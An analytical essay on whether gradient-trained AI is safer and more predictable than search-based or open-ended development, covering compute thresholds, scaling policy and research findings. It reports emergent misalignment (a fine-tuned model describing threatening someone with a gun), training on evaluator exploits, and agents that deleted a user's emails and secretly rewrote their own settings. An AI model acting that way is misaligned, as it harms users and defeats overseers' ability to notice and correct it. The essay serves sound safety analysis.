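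The policy also sets a threshold for automated AI research, and reaching it calls for much stronger safeguards. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much compute and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

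A search that found a training method nine times as efficient would produce that 81-fold gain in an otherwise ordinary year. The gain might still not meet Anthropic's threshold, because the company also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, and a single lucky discovery may not be part of a trend. Anthropic would also learn of the gain only after the search had found the method.

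Anthropic's earlier policy relied more openly on smooth progress. It called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin intended to keep tests valid as models were scaled up. In a 2024 review of the policy's first year, included in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because its methods could not predict capabilities that far ahead with confidence. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions in future. That reasoning is sensible for larger training runs, but would not apply to a search that depended on a single hit.

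The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and the tester keeps the best. A test that omits even this small search can underestimate what users could get from the model by searching. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and began to track such gaps. In February 2026 it also reported that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a new model had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

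### How large are searches, compared with the thresholds?

The Commission's guidelines include formulas that let us compare existing searches with the legal limits. Training a typical language model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Running it takes about 2, because it doesn't require computing gradients.

If a model with 100 billion parameters proposes 10,000 candidates at 30,000 tokens each, the search processes 300 million tokens and uses 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, excluding the compute needed to test the candidates. The figure of 30,000 tokens is within the range that Oved and colleagues measured. The EU threshold is about 170,000 times higher than this total, and the American one is about 1.7 million times higher.

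Searches that train their candidates use more compute. The Commission estimates that 200,000 hours on an older type of AI chip amount to about 10²³ operations. On similar chips, ASI-Arch's 20,000 hours would come to about 10²² operations, a thousandth of the EU threshold.

So even if developers had to add search compute to their training totals, searches of this size would almost never change which models the law covers. A rule to cover these searches would need a separate and much lower limit.

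### Arguments for and against counting it

The best argument for counting search compute is that developers know their budgets in advance. They may not know whether a search will find something dangerous, but they can report that they plan to use 10²⁴ operations on it. The EU already requires providers to give notice when they expect a model to cross the training-compute threshold. Notice of a large search would be most useful if success depended on luck, since the authorities would have no other warning.

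Excluding search from the thresholds also gives developers an incentive to shift compute from training to search. A company just below a training threshold could use its next 10²⁴ operations for a search instead of more training and keep its model outside the rules. The current treatment is also inconsistent. In the EU, whether the compute for generating 100 samples counts depends on whether the best 10 are later used for training, even though a capable agent program could be as dangerous as a retrained model.

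A serious objection is that most heavy use of AI models is harmless. A chatbot running on the same 100-billion-parameter model might handle a billion requests a day, each with 1,000 tokens. Every 26 seconds, it would use as much compute as the 10,000-candidate search, and it would pass 10²⁵ operations in 50 days. A rule based on total use would apply to every popular chatbot long before it applied to a search for learning algorithms. Even a rule limited to searches would mostly apply to harmless ones, such as searches for ways to pack circles or schedule databases.

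Developers could also split a search into pieces. If the trials are independent, a hundred runs of 10,000 trials have the same chance of success as one run of a million. A search that builds on its own progress would do worse if each piece started from scratch, but a developer can save the candidates and load them into the next run. Regulators could respond by adding up the compute used in all runs that descend from the same saved candidates. The American laws already do something similar for models by adding the compute used for later modifications to the original total.

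Such a rule would be difficult to enforce. A company that rents out a model can see how many tokens a customer uses, but a search spread over several accounts and suppliers would look like ordinary business. When a developer uses its own hardware, outsiders see even less. Large developers could at least keep records for someone else to check. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to log all its critical AI-development activities, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If a company promised in its framework to record large searches, the auditors could check whether it had.

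A narrower rule could apply only to searches whose candidates are AI agents or learning algorithms. That would exclude chatbots and most scientific uses and match the concern Clune raised. Regulators would have to settle borderline cases, such as a search for faster matrix multiplication that also speeds up AI training.

Compute would be a poor guide to which of AutoML-Zero's searches was closest to success. A limit between 100 and 1,000 processes would have exempted the full method, which sometimes succeeded with 100 processes, but applied to the two simplest versions, which never succeeded with 1,000.

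## Is gradient-based development safer because it is easier to predict?

Limits on training compute make sense partly because the results of gradient-based training vary fairly regularly with compute. This regularity is also the main reason to think gradient-based development is safer than search, since a developer who can tell roughly what the next model will do has time to prepare for it.

### What developers can know before and during training

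Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that scaling laws were making the development of large models less like trial and error and more like engineering. Developers could calculate how much compute they would need to reach a given loss and decide in advance whether it was worth paying for. If a search depends on a chance discovery, they could at best calculate the odds of success.

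According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), newer work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that loss corresponds to capability across changes in size, architecture and the way a model splits text into tokens, as long as the training data stays the same. If this also holds for architectures that a search invents, a new architecture's loss would roughly indicate what it can do, and architecture search would bring few surprises of its own. But developers often change the training data between models.

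Performance on a single task can still improve, stall or get worse as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of predicting these changes to averaging, which hides how the loss changes on particular tokens. A forecasting network that used the separate token losses did 44 percent better than standard S-shaped scaling laws across 66 tasks. A search over programs usually has no comparable record that a forecasting network could learn from.

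Gradient training also produces a series of slightly different copies of one model, which developers can test during training. Such tests can be useful for studying *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after being trained to write insecure code, also expressed a willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated things. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models, with two training runs for each. They saved copies during training and had the models complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

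Seven runs ended in misalignment, meaning the model scored significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code. In five of them, an earlier copy of the model had already learned at least 90 percent of the coding task without showing significant misalignment. The table gives the results for the two models that became misaligned in both runs.

| Model | Run | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the task learned by then |
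|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75% |

This is good evidence for testing saved copies, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the problem. Qwen's last safe step moved from 24 to 12 when only the random numbers changed, so a developer who reused the first run's stopping point would have stopped the second run too late. And the tests worked because the researchers already knew what kind of misconduct to look for.

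A familiar architecture is another advantage. Ecoffet and colleagues pointed out that methods for interpreting neural networks often require manual work and suit only particular architectures. If a search invented its own architecture, researchers might have to reverse-engineer it, as neuroscientists are still trying to do with the brain.

### What the loss leaves out

Ganguli and colleagues argued that a model's loss is easier to predict than any single ability, just as a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on one day. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters could almost never add three-digit numbers, while the one with 175 billion got 80 percent right. Later researchers have disputed how many of these jumps result from how the tests are scored, but a developer who forecasts only the loss still doesn't know which abilities the model will have at that loss.

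Some abilities also go unnoticed because nobody has tried the right input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues added that predictable returns encourage investment. Predictability could therefore make AI development less safe overall if it leads companies to build larger models before anyone understands the current ones.

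Conduct is even harder to forecast from a training curve. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment typically appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so it would have been hard to foresee from the task performance curve. Trials on small models would have been misleading too. The only two models that became misaligned in both runs had more than 200 billion parameters each, and most of the smaller models never became misaligned.

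A model's conduct after training may be partly predictable from its internal activity beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity on test questions before any narrow training and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules on one task, but found no strong run that behaved better at a similar or lower training loss. This result is less encouraging than Schreiber and Goldstein's and suggests that stopping early may not work for every task.

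Developers may know the architecture of a trained network and still not understand how it works. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing parents from 15 candidates at a time, with no fixed target. The researchers trained the second with gradients to copy the first network's output.

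The evolved and trained networks produced effectively identical pictures of a skull, but they were very different inside. Changing one number in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The evolved network represented the skull's symmetry early and reused it, whereas the trained network built the two sides separately.

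People chose the images, the networks were tiny, and only the evolved network came from a search without a target, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution generally produces clearer networks. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce similar tangles when they pursue a single fixed goal. Their evidence from language models is more limited. In one example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but in none of three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese.

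### Fixed goals and open-ended ones

Unlike gradient training, Picbreeder used trial and error and had no fixed goal. Much of the writing on the safety of search is about the lack of a fixed goal. Ecoffet and colleagues contrast *directed search*, which optimises towards a stated goal, with the open-ended search that Clune favours. Both kinds of search can use gradients or evolution.

| | Fixed goal | Open-ended |
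|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Training a language model to predict text | AdA, an agent that keeps getting new games suited to its ability |
| Trial and error | Evolving a program that packs items into bins | Picbreeder |

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a search can go wrong. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter wants, which includes not causing harm. The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm actually rewards. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn and act for themselves.

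Biological evolution shows how much an ideal objective, the explicit incentives and the incentives agents end up with can differ. Suppose evolution's ideal objective had been beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentives were survival and reproduction, not intelligence. Humans ended up with incentives such as hunger and sexual desire, which helped their ancestors reproduce, but hunger now also leads to obesity, and sexual desire coexists with birth control.

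In directed search, the gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives is usually small, since someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentives are a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something useful, and the experimenter has about as much control as a regulator has over an economy. But any system that produces learning agents can develop a gap between the explicit incentives and the agents' own incentives, even if it has a fixed goal or uses gradients.

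Unlike most writers on AI safety, Ecoffet and colleagues see some good in the gap between what evolution selected for and what people pursue. If people had pursued only reproduction, they would have discarded art, justice and most of what makes life worthwhile. An AI that could question a flawed objective might be safer than one that pursued it relentlessly. But that depends on where its questioning led, and humans are the only example. Experience with living things is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to fix.

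### Unpredictable by definition

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave open-endedness a mathematical definition. An observer watches a system's products up to time t and predicts the one that will appear at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error of that prediction. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

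- It is novel, meaning that for any fixed t, the error for some later product is always larger than for the ones before it.
- It is learnable, meaning that for any fixed T, the error falls as the observer watches for longer.

AdA and the Go program AlphaGo, both trained with reinforcement learning, count as open-ended for human observers, though AdA's novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. Language models trained on a fixed set of data are not open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything in the data.

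Systems that meet the definition can differ in how much warning they give an observer. If ℓ(t, T) = T − t, both conditions hold, and the error for the next product is always 1. Long-range forecasts fail, but a developer who tests every product does not fall further behind. If ℓ(t, T) = T² − t², both conditions also hold, but the error for the next product is 2t + 1, which is 21 after ten products and 201 after a hundred. Even a developer who tests every product would be less and less prepared for the next one. Shah's steady stream of better algorithms resembles the first system.

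Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design", and want people to understand the products well enough to guide them. They add that, by their definition, a system is no longer open-ended for people who can no longer learn from its products. This provides no protection, since the system could keep running.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the case for caution. When an agent optimises a fixed reward, people can at least predict that it will favour actions that earn more reward. An open-ended system gives them no such basis. Safety tests can also expire. If h(A) is the harm that a product A would do and Mₜ is what the observer has learned by time t, the estimated risk is

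Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ].

A developer may find this risk acceptable for the next product but too high for a later one, so testing once at the start is not enough.

The examples come from OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. In one reported case, an agent's working memory filled up, it lost an instruction to ask before acting, and it began deleting the user's emails. In another, an agent added instructions to its own settings file every night, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Neither case involved evolutionary search. They show that agents that change as they run can be hard to predict, even when they run on a gradient-trained model.

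A search's results can be unpredictable and still harmless. Nobody can say in advance how a search will pack 30 circles into a square, but the result will be an arrangement of circles. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply misalignment. A search is dangerous only if it can produce something harmful, which depends on what its candidates can do.

They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse. They cite a registry of add-ons for OpenClaw that grew to more than 5,400 entries within 60 days of launch and in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Without a comparison with slower-growing registries, that number is weak evidence of a trade-off. A better automatic test could also make a search faster and safer, so the trade-off is probably not as strict as they suggest.

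One of their proposals is to limit how much each product may differ from the last. This would help if small changes in a program always caused small changes in ability. But in the earlier example of a design that does nothing until all ten parts are right, the last edit is as small as the others and produces all of the ability.

### Clune's reasons for going ahead

Clune gives three reasons for working on self-improving AI. He thinks the benefits, such as curing diseases and creating abundance, outweigh the risks. He believes people will inevitably build such systems, so it is better for those who care about safety to take part. And he thinks open-ended algorithms can make AI safer, because he and his colleagues have used them to find unexpected abilities and failures in leading models.

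The first reason doesn't address sudden gains, except as one of the risks people would have to count, and Clune gives no figures for either side. The second reason could justify joining a race, but it doesn't show that open-ended search is the right method to use. Someone who thought self-improving AI was inevitable could still prefer methods that give more warning.

His third reason comes closest to an answer. A developer could pause a search and use such tools on its latest candidates, which would probably reveal abilities that fixed tests miss. But the tools can examine only existing systems, so they can't show when an ability will arrive. They are also searches, and may miss something rare. Sheth and colleagues say that open-ended methods have an important point in their favour because they can be used for stress-testing, but that this does not remove the need to analyse the risks.

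Clune also promises that his company, Recursive, will expand its safety work as needed while the technology grows more powerful. That plan is sensible if progress is visible, but in the step-change he described in 2019, the need for more safety work would become apparent only after the powerful system existed.

### When a search produces something easier to check

Nobody can test a language model on every possible text, so a search can be the safer option if its result is a short program that people can read and a computer can check. For example, a computer can prove that AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices works for every pair of matrices. Each of the 16 numbers in the result is a sum of products of one number from each matrix, and there are 256 possible products, so the computer only has to check 16 × 256 = 4,096 coefficients.

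Even without a proof, researchers can break a short program down into a few named techniques, as they did with AutoML-Zero's best algorithm, but they can't do this with a language model's parameters.

However, evolved programs are not always readable. For example, most of the instructions behind EQU also served other functions. AlphaEvolve's programs are easier to follow mainly because the language model that edits them learned from code that people wrote. So gradient-based training is part of the reason these searches produce clear results.

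A checkable score also covers only what it measures, as the transaction-scheduling exploit showed.

Being able to read what a search produces helps least when the product is a learning algorithm, which is the kind of product that worried Clune in 2019. The rule for gradient descent fits on one line, but reading it does not show what a network with billions of parameters will do after training. Even if researchers understood a learning algorithm that a search produced, they might not understand the systems it trains.

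### Gradient-trained models that search

Most recent searches for programs and agents use a language model to propose candidates. Hughes and colleagues recommend this combination because language models have learned human ideas about what is interesting and can guide a search towards useful products. Sheth and colleagues are mainly concerned about agents of this kind. A developer who uses one has already chosen gradient-based training but still has to decide what the trained model will search for.

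| Product of the search | What the developer can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A program for one narrow task | Its code and its results | Whether the score rewards the right thing |
| A network architecture, trained on familiar data | Its loss | Particular abilities and conduct |
| An agent program around a fixed model | Its code and its behaviour in tests | What the model will do with new tools or in new situations |
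| An agent that keeps changing itself | The current version | Every later version |

Adding a search for narrow programs to a language model need not make development much less predictable in the ways that matter for safety. But the forecast for the original model could soon be of little use for agents that keep changing themselves. Uncertainty about the next model also makes the results of any search that uses it to propose candidates harder to predict.

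Training a model on programs found by a search can create a further risk, because some of those programs may exploit errors in the evaluator. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which training a model on such exploits caused broader misalignment, even though the examples contained nothing harmful. The effect was weak or absent in the smaller Qwen models tested. A developer who trains a model on search results without checking them could therefore turn a harmless scoring error into a change in the model's behavior.

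Showing the programs to the model may be less risky than training it on them. A language-model search normally does this by putting earlier candidates in the prompt. In another study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, examples of insecure code in a prompt caused no misalignment, although medical and security examples sometimes did. This suggests that a developer could use an evolved program without much effect on the model that wrote it, but should be more careful about training on it.

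### Where the two sides really differ

People disagree partly because they are worried about different events. Those who mainly fear a sudden rise in ability have good reason to prefer gradient-based training with a familiar method, because its average progress is much easier to forecast. These forecasts are much less useful to someone who mainly fears bad behavior in a model of known ability. Better predictions of behavior from small models would strengthen the case for gradient-based training, but Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that such predictions are still unreliable.

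The two sides also disagree about how closely an AI should follow the incentives its makers chose. If any departure is a failure, open-ended search looks like a poor way to build an agent. Ecoffet and colleagues think some departures could be improvements, as they were for humans. Experiments could show how often agents depart from their incentives, but people would still disagree about which departures were good.

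A third disagreement is about whether people watching an open-ended search can keep up with what it produces. Researchers could test this now by predicting, before each round, how the next candidates will do on a range of tests, and then recording how wrong they were. If the errors stayed about the same as the search went on, the system would resemble the first of the two formulas above, and regular testing could keep up with it. If the errors grew from round to round, the developer would have a reason to stop, even if no candidate had yet done anything alarming. The search could still find a much more capable candidate by luck from one round to the next, with no rise in the errors beforehand.
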